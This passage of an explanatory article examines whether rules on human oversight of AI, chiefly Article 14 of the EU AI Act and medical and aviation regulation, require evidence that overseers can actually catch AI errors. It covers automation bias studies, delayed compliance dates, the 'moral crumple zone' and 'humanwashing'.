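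Experiments can provide better evidence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI. The researchers could calculate this because they knew the right answers and had the clinicians work both with and without the AI. Article 14 requires an overseer who can detect and correct failures, but it doesn't specify what evidence would show that ability, or expressly require a provider to run such a test.

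*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects compliance testing to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for companies that use language models in hiring, which includes explaining how they train overseers, what information overseers get to counter automation bias, and whether more than one person reviews each case. A company could explain all three without measuring whether its recruiters notice a bad ranking.

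A technical standard may settle how much testing providers need to do. Companies can use European standards to show that they comply with the Act. The draft on human oversight, which the German standards body DIN published in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". If the final version makes such tests a condition of compliance, providers will have to do much more than print a warning. Public consultation on the draft ended on October 7.

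Late standards are also one reason why Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adopted one the following July. The new date is December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same law weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

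### Medicine and aviation

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision-support software from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The developer has to make that review possible, but doesn't have to show that clinicians notice when the basis is wrong. This is a weak safeguard, because explanations have done little to help people catch errors.

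The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects more for the devices it does regulate. In 2021 it published guiding principles with the Canadian and British regulators, including that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team and not just the model. Its 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing devices with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users if mistakes in using them could cause serious harm. Fifteen nurses are enough to find a confusing button, but too few to reliably detect a drop in the accuracy of their decisions. If each made two decisions with a misleading prediction and two without the tool, the test would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75 to 60 per cent.

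Other medical guidance is voluntary. The American Medical Association's *AI tool evaluation guide* advises doctors to consider whether a tool fits their workflow and whether there is a plan to monitor it once it is in use. The *Responsible AI Checklist* (2024) from CHAI, a coalition of US health organizations, is meant mainly for self-review by developers and users. DECIDE-AI, an international guideline for reporting early trials of decision aids in live care, covers human factors and safety. Researchers who follow it will produce some of the relevant evidence, but it doesn't require hospitals to run trials.

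In Europe, a medical decision aid must meet the rules for medical devices, which require clinical evidence and measures to reduce errors in use. Many such aids will also come under Article 14 of the AI Act in 2028. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements where the device rules already give equal protection, so the details could still change.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. US and European rules for large aircraft require manufacturers to show that trained pilots can do their tasks safely with the cockpit equipment. Of the rules described here, these come closest to requiring evidence about people and machine together, though they don't require a test at every level of machine performance.

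The European Union Aviation Safety Agency added guidance on machine learning in 2024, covering systems that assist people or work with them as a team. It expects such a system to monitor whether its inputs are still within its operational design domain and to tell the user when they aren't. Tests with pilots are still needed to show that a pilot can respond to such an alert in time. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Under the 2026 law, the Commission must take the article's requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, which leaves it more freedom than a duty to comply would.

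### Who takes the blame?

If a rule requires only that an overseer exists, a company can comply by giving someone a screen and the title of overseer. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the result a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

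In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame, but federal investigators also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency.

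In *AI enters the exam room*, Schellmann (2026) reports a similar concern among nurses, who still bear the risk when an alert is wrong. They face the double bind that Woods described because they are responsible for the patient but have little say over the tool.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" with greenwashing. They point out that the GDPR gives companies a reason to add a person who changes nothing, because its protections against automated decisions apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The AI Act gives companies less reason to add such a person. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines make clear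 that adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

Lawmakers knew about many of these problems and required oversight anyway. A European Parliament opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier warned that people may trust AI over their own judgment and lose chances to practise their skills. It also accepted that having a human in the loop isn't always feasible. Parliament's answer was to combine oversight with training and safer design. According to Gaube and colleagues, Article 14 is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards have been applied.

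Some of those risks involve more than accuracy. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a hiring system must select every group at a rate at least 80 per cent as high as the most successful group's. It invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. Inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. The percentage alone can't show whether the process was unfair, so someone has to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may also reflect a choice to accept some human mistakes so that people keep making the decisions.

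These are good reasons to want a person involved, but they don't show that the person can do the job. Ben Green proposed in 2022 that government agencies be required to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A small town could hardly afford a test with 100 participants, but a provider that sells the same system to hundreds of towns could run one and share the results. Each town would then check whether its own staff have the same training and as much time per case as the test participants.
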